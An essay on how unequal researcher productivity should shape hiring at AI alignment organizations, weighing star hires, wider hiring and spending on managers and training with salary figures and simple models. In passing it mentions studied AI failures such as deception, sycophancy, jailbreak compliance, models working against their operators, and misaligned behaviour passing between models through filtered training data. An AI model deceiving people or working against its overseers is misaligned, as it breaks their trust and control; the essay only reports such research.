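# How unequal researcher productivity should shape hiring at AI alignment organizations

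## What unequal productivity means and what alignment organizations must decide

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Some of it tackles failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Other work prepares for systems that do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

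In many research fields, a small share of researchers produces a large share of the papers and citations. If alignment research is similar, one hire may matter more to an alignment organization than the next ten, and it may be impossible to tell which one until years after hiring them.

### Who employs alignment researchers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, whose staff can study the newest models from the inside. Independent non-profits work from outside. Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model is working against its operators, and METR measures what AI agents can do. Some university groups do similar work. Governments now employ people in the field too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its nearest American counterpart.

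Fellowship programs take people on for a limited period, usually under a senior mentor, and then send them out to the other employers. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* AI companies run fellowships too. In one project from Anthropic's program, fellows had a "teacher" model with a fondness for owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the fondness, but only when the two models shared the same base model. Misaligned behavior passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that most of those now working in AI safety are at non-profits. It relied on LinkedIn profiles and quick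 judgements about who counted, and its author calls the results directional.

The non-profits and many of the fellowships rely on grants. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as sources of money, and suspects that the fortunes of two long-standing donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also depend heavily on AI. A fall in AI valuations could therefore reduce what many funders can give at the same time, so employers that rely on these grants have reason to be careful about long and expensive commitments.

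### How many people there are to hire

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate of the field's size, about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It covers every organization found through web searches and an AI research tool, and estimates each one's relevant staff from its website. The same author estimated about 400 for 2022. Technical staff had grown about 21 percent a year, and at that rate would number more than 700 by late 2026.

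The method counts only staff at organizations that identify themselves with AI safety, so it misses university researchers who work on the same problems under another label. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, replied that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups.

Olson (2026) made a separate count for the AI companies in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, where the 2025 list had 15 people in technical safety. The gap is mostly due to differences in what each author counts as safety work. Benjamin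 Todd, a founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, has guessed from his knowledge of the organizations that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

The field is small even by the larger guesses. If it has 1,100 people, an organization that sets out to hire only from the top one percent is competing for about eleven people, most of whom already have jobs in the field.

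### Heavy tails and top shares

A distribution of output has a heavy tail when a small group at the top accounts for a large share of the total. Tails can be more or less heavy, and the simplest measure is the top share, which is the fraction of all output that comes from the top 1 or 10 percent of people. If everyone produced the same amount, the top 10 percent would produce 10 percent of the total.

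Here are two invented teams of ten researchers. Each team produces 100 units of useful research, and each row is ordered from the most productive member to the least.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 23 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Team B | 38 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With ten people, the top 10 percent is one person. In Team A that person produces 23 percent of the total, which is close to the share in ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of a research review by Todd and Max Daniel, puts the top tenth at around a quarter of output in many regular jobs. In Team B the best researcher produces 38 percent, more than six times as much as a mid-ranked colleague. The bottom five together produce 15 percent, so losing the best researcher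 would hurt Team B more than losing the whole lower half. Real distributions can be far more unequal than either team's. In a sample from the start-up program Y Combinator, around 1 percent of founders held 80 percent of the equity, whereas in regular jobs the top 1 percent account for 3 to 4 percent of output.

Research output might look like Team B because abilities multiply. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of technical skill, persistence, clear writing, the ability to work with others, and research taste (skill at choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing). Someone 20 percent better than a colleague on all five produces 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as much. If the five were added instead, the advantage would be only 20 percent. A low score on one factor also lowers the whole product, so a brilliant engineer who keeps choosing pointless experiments produces little.

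The product of many independent factors tends to follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This is because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of many independent influences tend towards a bell curve. The spread of a log-normal distribution depends only on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. At a sigma of zero, everyone is equal. Team A is close to what a sigma of 0.6 gives, and Team B to a sigma of 1. A short formula converts any sigma into a top share.

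Popular accounts more often describe productivity with a "power law", which has a heavier extreme tail than the log-normal. 80,000 Hours cautions that the two are very hard to tell apart in real data, that many papers get this wrong, and that the log-normal usually seems to fit better if either does. It recommends reporting the share of output that comes from the top performers instead of arguing about the curve. This is sensible for hiring, since employers mainly care how much the best people add.

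### What an employer can know in advance

All of this describes realised output, what a researcher turned out to produce, luck included. In studies, "stars" are usually people in the top few percent of their field by realised output, though the exact cutoff varies. An employer has to hire on forecast output instead, the amount it can expect a candidate to produce given what it knows when it decides.

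Results can be very unequal even when no one could have predicted who would do best. Imagine a lottery with 1,000 tickets at a dollar each and a single prize of $500. After the draw, one ticket holds all the winnings, but before the draw every ticket was worth fifty cents. A buyer who studied past winners and paid extra for a ticket that resembled them would have wasted the extra money. If scientific success worked like this, the heavy tail in researchers' past output would be real, but employers could not use it to choose whom to hire.

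Selection validity is the correlation between an assessment made at hiring and later performance. At 0, the assessment is no better than a lottery, and at 1, it ranks candidates perfectly. Suppose output in a field is log-normal with a sigma of 1, so that the tenth of researchers who turn out best produce about 39 percent of the total. If an employer's assessment has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of later output, its forecasts have a sigma of only 0.5, and the tenth of candidates who look best can be expected to produce about 22 percent. A field as unequal as Team B therefore looks about as unequal as Team A when the employer is making offers.

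Like luck, citation patterns can inflate a researcher's record. Papers that already have many citations attract disproportionately more, so citations may be more unequally distributed than the ability behind them. Allowing for all this, 80,000 Hours still guesses that forecast output is heavy-tailed in some important fields, with science the best-supported case, though less so than a naive reading of past records would imply. This judgement rests on the mechanisms as well as the data. An employer most needs to know how much less heavy-tailed forecast output is than past output.

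### The decision

An organization with a fixed budget equal to ten ordinary researchers' salaries could spend it all on one very expensive researcher or hire ten ordinary ones. It could also hire fewer researchers and spend the rest on people and programs that make researchers more productive, such as software engineers, training, and research managers, who support and supervise researchers without necessarily doing research themselves.

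The first option is realistic because the market for well-known researchers is tight. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers had far outpaced supply, and that Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some of its staff to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. In a field with a sigma of 1, a researcher at the 99th percentile produces about ten times as much as the median researcher, so paying ten salaries for one is roughly fair based on realised output. The price looks high based on forecast output, because with the same 0.5 correlation as before, an organization should expect a candidate who *looks* like the best in a hundred to produce only about three times as much as one who looks average.

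That sum leaves out several things, some of which favor the expensive hire. The most important is spillover, the change in other people's output that a researcher's presence causes. For example, counting a researcher's own papers misses the value of steering nine colleagues away from a dead end. Ten ordinary hires also cost more than ten salaries, because they need computing power and supervision. Every organization has a limited mentoring capacity, the number of junior researchers its senior staff can supervise without quality falling. Beyond that number, an extra junior hire may slow everyone else down.

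A hire can also be a gain for one organization without being a gain for the field. When Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic gained him and the field's headcount stayed the same. The move may still have been good for alignment if he could do better work there; according to Fortune, he criticized OpenAI when he left for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A funder who cares about the whole field should value an expensive hire by the difference the move makes to the person's work, whereas a company may count all of that work as a gain. Conversely, a company may undervalue field-building, meaning work that enlarges or improves a whole research field through fellowships, training or matching people with employers, because much of the benefit goes to organizations that did not pay for it.

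People tend to take one of three positions on how to spend the money. The first is that the best few researchers are so much better than the rest, and so easy to recognize, that an organization should pay what they cost and give them whatever resources they can use. The second is that employers cannot identify the best researchers confidently enough to justify this, and that the field gains more from hiring a larger number of good ones. The third is that alignment is short of the managers, engineers, mentors and training that let researchers do good work, and that additional money should go to those needs.

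People who hold these positions can agree that output is unequal and disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. It matters a great deal how heavy the tail is, since at Team A's level of inequality even perfect selection would rarely justify paying one person ten salaries. Whether early careers and hiring procedures reveal who will be at the top matters just as much. Stars also affect the people around them, and that effect could be large enough to justify concentrating resources on a few researchers when their own output would not, or it could be negative. Another question is whether a researcher who already has a team and a large computing budget makes good use of more. Finally, AI systems now do part of the research, which might make a person with excellent research taste far more valuable, by giving them as much help as they can direct, or might erode the advantage that made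 them expensive.

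## The case for concentrating on a few outstanding researchers

The argument for spending a whole budget on one or two exceptional researchers has four premises, and unequal output is only one of them.

1. Researchers differ enormously in how much they produce.
2. Employers can predict part of that difference before they hire.
3. Many ordinary contributions do not add up to an important insight.
4. Every extra person takes time from everyone else.

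Predictable differences in researchers' output are a reason to hire carefully, but an organization could do that and still hire everyone whose work was worth more than their salary. A small team makes sense only if ordinary researchers cannot produce what the best ones do, or if they cost more than their salaries.

### How small advantages multiply

In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why a few scientists published far more than the rest. *How much does performance differ between people?*, the 2021 review by Daniel and Todd behind the 80,000 Hours summary, describes his two suggestions. One is that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. Someone who can hold five ideas in mind has 10 possible pairs to connect, and someone who can hold seven has 21, so a modest difference in capacity more than doubles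 the number of pairs.

Shockley's other idea is that a researcher's output depends on eight abilities multiplied together: spotting a good problem, working on it, noticing when a result is worthwhile, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing well enough, making use of criticism, submitting the paper, and persevering through revisions. He put both ideas under the heading "Speculations". He later took up eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a commentary by an ecologist, finds the roots of those views in the 1957 paper. But the abilities would multiply in the same way whether people are born with them or learn them.

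In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a stricter model of production, in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a research project has eight stages, one for each ability on Shockley's list, and fails if any stage goes wrong. If a researcher has the same chance of getting through each stage, the chance of finishing the project is that number raised to the eighth power.

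| Chance of success at each stage | Projects finished out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17 |
| 85% | 27 |
| 90% | 43 |
| 95% | 66 |
| 95% at seven stages, 50% at one | 35 |

If a project has eight stages that must all succeed, a researcher who succeeds at each stage 95 percent of the time finishes four times as many projects as a colleague who succeeds 80 percent of the time, despite being less than a fifth better at any one stage. But a serious weakness at one stage would put the stronger researcher behind that colleague. Even someone who never failed would finish only six times as many projects as the colleague, so paying that person ten times as much makes sense only if the finished projects are also better.

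Whether multiplying abilities produces a heavy tail depends on how much each ability varies and how strongly the abilities are correlated. If Shockley's eight abilities varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 15 percent, the top tenth of researchers would produce about 20 percent of the total, which is less than in many regular jobs. If the abilities had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, that share would be about 35 percent. Zener (1968) worked out how to infer the number of factors from the shape of a productivity curve, but only after assuming how each factor varies. A skewed curve alone therefore cannot show whether many small advantages or a few large ones produced it.

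Some psychologists doubt that abilities multiply. Daniel and Todd cite a 1998 analysis of four data sets and a 2017 meta-analysis, both of which favored models that add traits such as intelligence and personality. Adding them would make the differences between people much smaller. Defenders of the multiplicative model can reply that this evidence comes largely from ordinary jobs, whereas a research project can fail at any of several stages. I find that reply plausible for research, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

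### Recognizing the best before hiring them

Even if realised output is heavy-tailed, and even if an employer can measure something that correlates with it, forecast output may be fairly equal. Daniel and Todd give the example of a job in which performance is intelligence multiplied by luck. Intelligence follows a bell curve and the employer can test it. Luck is log-normal and nobody can see it coming. For a candidate with intelligence X, the forecast is

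expected performance = X × (average luck).

Average luck is the same for everybody, so the forecasts vary only as much as intelligence does.

Daniel and Todd reply that employers can often measure many of the factors that matter. In their toy model, performance is the product of 50 factors an employer can measure and 50 it cannot. The measurable part is also a product of many factors, so it too has a heavy tail. If all 100 factors vary equally and together give a sigma of 1, the forecasts have a sigma of about 0.7. The tenth of candidates with the highest forecasts can then be expected to produce about 28 percent of the total, compared with 39 percent for the tenth who turn out best. Daniel and Todd say their broader guess, that heavy-tailed forecasts are common in complex work, rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed.

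A reader of Daniel and Todd objected that venture capitalists, who have a strong incentive to predict success, back as many plausible winners as they can afford. Todd replied that most of them choose from the top 1 to 5 percent of start-ups, and that luck mostly determines which of those succeed. Todd thereby conceded much of the objection. An employer in a field of 1,100 people might be able to list the top 5 percent, or 55 people, without knowing which of them will do the best work. It would then have good reason to hire from the list, but little reason to pay one person on it ten times as much as another.

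Drawing on the review, 80,000 Hours recommends "investing a great deal in advertising and selection" where output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable. This does not mean that an employer should pay any price for the person it finds, and Todd warns in the same summary that differences in performance are "often oversold". The review mentions two popular examples: a Netflix presentation that claims, without a source, that the best people in creative work are ten times better than the average, and a Google executive's reported figure of 300 times for engineers. The summary itself overstates the gains a little when it suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. At a sigma of 1, the gains are about 1.6 and 2.2 times.

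The review left its authors "a little less confident" that very heavy-tailed forecasts are widespread, but they still advise employers who are unsure to lean partly towards the heavy-tailed view. Suppose an employer thinks forecast output is equally likely to have a sigma of 1 or 0.5. A candidate who looks like the best in a hundred would be worth about ten median candidates if sigma is 1 and three if it is 0.5, so the employer should value that candidate at between six and seven.

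### Insights that many people cannot assemble

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income. This requires that buyers not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that a seller be able to serve many more buyers at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can then sell recordings to almost the whole market. A reader of Daniel and Todd made the same point with textbooks. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so a publisher should look for the best author it can get, whereas a local landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper.

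In some alignment research, most of the value comes from the best result. Once someone publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every AI company can use it, and a slightly worse method that appears the same week adds little. People who favor concentrating on a few outstanding researchers think that the most important open problems are of this kind, and that ten competent researchers may never find what one person with exceptional research taste would.

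However, Rosen's model explains what stars earn, which can be far more than they add. If a textbook is 2 percent better than its nearest rival and takes the entire market, its author collects all the royalties, but students get a book that is only 2 percent better. Another forum reader made a similar argument about grants. If a funder backs a researcher who is not quite the best, the work is probably not much worse, and the best person will build on it anyway. A thousand extra citations would not justify a thousand times the money. A star's value to alignment depends on how much worse, or how much later, the result would have been without them. The delay may be a few months for a method that several groups are close to finding, but it could be years for an idea that nobody else is pursuing.

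Kremer gives another reason to put strong people together. Suppose there are two projects, each with two tasks that must both succeed. Two workers succeed at their tasks 90 percent of the time, and two succeed 60 percent of the time. If the strong workers are paired, the projects have success probabilities of 0.81 and 0.36, for an expected 1.17 successes. If each strong worker is paired with a weaker one, both projects have a probability of 0.54, for an expected 1.08. A strong colleague is worth most to a team that is already strong, so such a team can outbid the others, and pay rises steeply with skill. This is a better argument for a team with no weak members, including engineers, than for one star surrounded by ordinary staff.

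The model also assumes that extra people cannot make up for lower skill, but in research they sometimes can. Suppose two researchers who each succeed 80 percent of the time attempt every stage separately, and move on if either gets it right. They pass each stage 96 percent of the time and finish 72 projects out of 100, compared with 66 for the single researcher at 95 percent. This works if their mistakes are independent and they can tell which of them was right. Both conditions are reasonable for finding a bug in an experiment, but much less so for choosing what to study, because two people with the same training may both miss the question that matters without noticing. The case for an expensive researcher is therefore strongest when an organization lacks research taste.

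### What each extra colleague costs

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Three people form three pairs, and ten people form 45. If every pair needs an hour a week, each person spends two hours a week talking to colleagues on a team of three and nine hours on a team of ten.

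Nine hours is an upper limit, because ten researchers seldom all need to talk to one another. They can split into three groups or work on unrelated projects, and most alignment organizations run several projects at once. Those who prefer small teams reply that somebody must still divide the work, read the results and correct the juniors, and that the person best able to do this is usually the outstanding researcher whose time they wanted to protect. This is a good argument against hiring more people than an organization can mentor, but a weak one against hiring experienced people who can run their own projects.

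### What employers pay

METR, the non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pays far more than most charities. A 2024 advert for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000. By late 2025, the range in its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert was $250,000 to $450,000, and in its 2026 *Member of Technical Staff* advert it is $286,000 to $503,000. METR also offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. According to its *Careers* page, applicants may face a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, and METR pays for the tests and trials. For one senior role, it asked for "evidence of outstanding achievement", such as founding a successful start-up. The referral bonus and paid trials are in line with Daniel and Todd's recommendation to spend heavily on finding and testing candidates.

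Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the organization was limited by people rather than money. She said that METR could raise the funds it needed and would ideally have many times its 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was close to that of AI companies but did not include shares.

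Barnes blames the shortage on the field having far too few researchers, and Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said he would be very happy if it had ten times as many people. METR's high pay and careful testing fit the case for concentration, but Barnes's wish for a much larger staff does not. The job that pays up to $503,000 is also mainly for running evaluations and building the software behind them, and demand for that work grows with the number of models. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. One brilliant evaluator could not do this for every company, and Irwin reports that there are too few skilled people to staff such a system.

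AI companies have offered some individual researchers much more. Shibu (2025) reported in *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec Is Offering*, using visa filings, that Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab paid three technical staff $450,000 each and a fourth $500,000, about the top of METR's range. Total packages for stars can be hundreds of times larger. Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · 2025* lists reported offers of more than $100 million, a package of about $300 million over four years, and one of about $1.5 billion that the researcher turned down. It also lists Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, through which Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. The four-year package works out to about $75 million a year, more than four times what METR would spend if it paid all 35 of its staff at the top of its range.

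These offers show how much an outstanding researcher can be worth to a company that spends billions on computing. A researcher who makes $10 billion of computing just 1 percent more productive saves the company $100 million. An alignment non-profit has no computing budget of that size. Its results may be useful to every AI company, but the companies don't pay for them, so the non-profit has to judge a researcher's worth without a market price that reflects it.

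## The case for hiring more widely

Those who favor hiring more widely usually accept that a few researchers will produce most of the important work, but they regard a very large salary for one impressive candidate as an expensive guess. An organization that cannot tell which candidate is worth ten salaries could instead hire ten people and find out from their work.

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) just after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He disagreed with people who held that talent follows a power law, so the field could stay small as long as its few best researchers had jobs. He argued that it is hard to predict who those researchers will be, and that the best can still gather in one organization once their work has shown who they are. He also pointed out that a power law looks the same at any scale, so an argument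 for stopping at 500 people would apply equally to stopping at 50 or 10,000.

If the field of about 1,100 people grew tenfold and the newcomers were as able as current members, its top one percent would grow from eleven people to 110. The newcomers might be less able, since the keenest people tend to arrive first. Hobbhahn was more hopeful because he had seen employers and training programs reject many good candidates. He guessed that the field had between two and twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The higher figure included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring before contributing. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate.

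### Ten ordinary hires or one expensive one

The comparison below still assumes a sigma of 1 and an assessment that has a correlation of 0.5 with later output. Both plans cost ten ordinary salaries, and the average researcher produces 1 unit.

| Plan | Expected total output | Expected output of the best person |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate who looks like the best in a hundred | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Ten people drawn at random from the field | 10 | 3.4 |

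Ten people chosen at random produce far more in total than one expensive candidate who looked like the best in a hundred. On average, even the best of the ten alone produces more than that candidate.

The result depends on how much the impressive candidate is paid. If the candidate cost three salaries, the two plans would give almost the same total, and the candidate would beat the best of three random hires by 2.8 to 1.9. The top of METR's 2026 pay range is less than twice the bottom. On that pay scale the impressive candidate is the better value, and the argument for hiring widely applies mainly to the much larger sums that AI companies offer.

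Spreading money over more people lets an employer learn who is good, which is useful only if the employer can then act on what it learns. It does not in itself raise the return on each dollar.

### The comparison with venture capital

Venture capital returns are very unequal. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, and the 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment accounted for about half of the gross return. At one large and successful firm, the scores that partners gave start-ups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The partners had already rejected the start-ups they thought implausible, so this correlation measures how well they ranked the ones they liked.

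Venture firms invest a little at first and much more in the start-ups that do well. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. A test has a one in ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10 percent. After a good result, the investor can expect to gain $890. The test is therefore worth up to $89, even though the investor will usually drop the project after seeing the result.

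A fellowship or fixed-term contract can serve as the test. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, so employers have plenty of partly tested candidates. Suppose that working with someone for half a year raises the correlation between predicted and actual productivity from 0.5 to 0.7. An employer that tried ten people and kept the three who did best would have researchers who produce about 1.9 times the average, compared with 1.6 times for the three who looked best before the trial. Because the employer also has to pay the other seven for half a year, the trial is worthwhile mainly if the three stay for several years.

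Venture firms make many bets, but they are also very selective. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied an early-stage firm in Chicago that considered 8,815 start-ups between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 of them and invested in 114, or about one in 77. Roughly 10 percent of all the start-ups it considered later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15 percent of those it scored and turned down and 32 percent of those it backed. The firm's money may have caused some of the difference, but Jang and Kaplan think selection more likely explains it, since the firm offered little practical help. An alignment organization that copied this firm would screen applicants rigorously, then make small bets on those who passed.

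Unlike an investor, who owns part of a company that succeeds, an employer can lose a researcher who turns out to be brilliant. In *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), Edward Lazear argued that employers like uncertain candidates because they can keep the good ones and dismiss the rest. The first employer gains from this only if it has some advantage over its rivals, such as private knowledge of how good the person is, and if part of the person's value is specific to that employer. Alignment researchers usually publish under their own names, so rivals soon learn who is good, and AI companies can outbid a non-profit. A funder who cares about the whole field loses much less when a researcher leaves, provided they keep working on alignment. Funders and fellowship programs therefore have a better reason to support many uncertain candidates than any single employer does.

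### When a lottery beats a screen

In a discussion of the review he wrote with Todd, Max Daniel suggested that an employer might sometimes do better by hiring at random than by screening. If productivity is log-normally distributed with a sigma of 1, mean output is about 1.65 times the median, because a few people at the top raise the average. A screen that favors typical candidates tends to select people near the median, so hiring at random would give higher expected output.

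Daniel's point is correct, but it applies only to employers who turn away nearly everyone outstanding. At a sigma of 1, the weakest 40 percent of researchers produce about 11 percent of the total output and the top tenth produce about 39 percent, so the remaining half produce about half. A screen that removed all of the weakest 40 percent, and also all of the top tenth because they seemed odd, would do no better than a lottery. If it let through just half of the top tenth, its hires would be about 27 percent more productive than the lottery's.

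Editors and reviewers at three leading medical journals chose well on average but showed no skill at spotting the very best papers. Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto and his colleagues traced 1,008 papers submitted to the journals. The 62 accepted papers drew more citations on average than the 757 that were rejected and then published elsewhere. Yet according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them before peer review. The summary in EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) suggests that screening for higher average quality may raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. But the 14 rejections don't show a bias against the best papers, because there were so many more rejected papers than accepted ones that all 14 would have come from the rejected group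 about a third of the time by chance.

*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field selects against people with a high tolerance for risk, and that its status and pay steer people towards research jobs and away from starting organizations.

An alignment organization that worries about losing unusual candidates could let one senior researcher offer a fixed-term contract over colleagues' doubts, and ask for wider agreement before making the job permanent. Major venture firms often use a similar rule, letting a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment but requiring a majority for later-stage ones. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that the firms let one partner decide early on to avoid missing exceptional start-ups.

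Another method is to give extra credit to candidates the employer knows little about, because it learns more from hiring them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé-screening program that does this, using a large company's records of applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs. They estimate that the company would have hired 27 percent of the applicants the program chose for interview, compared with 10 percent of those its recruiters chose. The figure was 32 percent for a conventional program that ignored uncertainty, so the extra credit lowered the hiring rate modestly. Li and colleagues mostly measured who got hired and had job performance data for only a small group, so their results provide little evidence about finding exceptional people.

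### Trying several research agendas

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work on systems much more capable than today's. Some researchers study the inner workings of models, others test models for dangerous behavior, and others look for ways to supervise systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Suppose there are five approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 10 percent if everyone pursues the same approach, and 41 percent if the field tries all five with enough people on each for a fair attempt. The real gain would be smaller, because approaches that share an assumption tend to fail together.

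More hiring does not guarantee more variety, however. Critics told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good agendas, and he replied that a new group could spend about a year replicating or extending other people's work while it developed its own ideas. One reader objected that this steers newcomers towards problems that already get attention, and that Hobbhahn had left out the option of thinking harder about the problem itself. I think the reader is right. Ten hires who all extend their mentors' project only put more people on the same idea, and a single researcher with an unusual idea may add more variety than all ten.

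### The cost of leaving posts empty

In 2026, interviewers who were themselves trying to move into AI safety spoke to 18 experienced professionals attempting the same move and to seven organization leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. One organization received 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Even so, posts stayed unfilled for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial.

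The sample is small, and most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers. People who had found jobs easily had little reason to respond. Many of those interviewed wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications, so their experience may differ from that of researchers. The interviews show that some job searches are very slow, but not how common such searches are.

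If an organization expects its work to matter most in the next three years and takes eight months to hire someone, it loses eight of that person's 36 possible months of work. To make up the lost time, the person must be about 29 percent more productive than someone it could have hired immediately. With a two-year horizon, the figure is 50 percent. Differences of that size between candidates are quite possible, so a long search can be worthwhile, but only if the later stages provide information that the earlier ones didn't.

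In a discussion of Nick's *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said hiring was slow because applicants with excellent credentials often lack the context or skills a job needs, and because organizations may not have enough managers to absorb more people. Nick replied that employers who truly felt the urgency would train strong people who were not yet a perfect fit and pay for the extra management. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers said they mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently from the start.

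Hiring someone with a track record is not always safe, though. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) used four decades of results to estimate the ability of football managers. More than a fifth of the experienced managers clubs hired were worse than the average recent novice, and about 40 percent fell below the standard that would have been best for the profession in the long run. Replacing that 40 percent with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the clubs lost a little by being cautious.

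### What a bad hire costs

The strongest argument against hiring widely is that an unsuccessful researcher takes up senior researchers' time as well as a salary. Suppose a senior researcher produces three times the field's average and spends a tenth of their time supervising each new hire. Each hire then reduces the senior's output by 0.3 of what an average researcher produces. With a sigma of 1, about a quarter of randomly chosen hires would produce less than that, leaving the organization worse off. The average hire would still add a net 0.7. But if supervision took a third of the senior's time, the average hire would add nothing on net, and only careful selection could make hiring worthwhile.

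Small organizations also have less room for mistakes. Another participant in the discussion of Nick's post noted that Google had nearly 50,000 employees when one of its executives recommended hiring for learning ability over expertise, and that an employer of that size can take more risk on any one person. In a team of ten, one poor hire is a tenth of the staff, and the other nine will notice if the standard has slipped. In Kremer's model, a weak member also does the most damage to a strong team. An employer can limit the harm by giving new people separate projects, but each project then needs someone to lead it.

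Funders face similar problems. When Hobbhahn published his argument, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, replied that giving seed money to new organizations often caused complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. She was also the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants, so Open Philanthropy could not assess every plausible grant even though it had money to spare.

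Hobbhahn gave Redwood Research as an example of a bet worth making. It had tried to grow fairly quickly and then decided to shrink, but he counted it as a success for the field because, even on the least favorable reading, it had produced many talented researchers.

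## The case for infrastructure and field-building

An organization needs people to help researchers choose problems, read their drafts, keep the computers running and pay them on time, whether it hires one star or ten ordinary researchers. Those who favor infrastructure and field-building think these support staff are scarcer than researchers, and would spend the next salary on hiring one or on training more of them.

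Suppose an organization has five senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors well. It can mentor ten juniors, and adding a research manager who can look after seven people would raise that to seventeen.

In 2024, yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an interview study for the MATS fellowship program. In the discussion below it, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. yams credited the manager with about half of the team's output, and so valued a manager at two and a half to five researchers.

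That value holds only if a shortage of supervision is limiting the organization's growth and good researchers are available to hire. An organization with enough supervision should ask how much a manager would improve the existing team. With eight researchers, a manager must raise everyone's output by 12.5 percent to add as much as another researcher of the same ability, but with twenty, 5 percent is enough.

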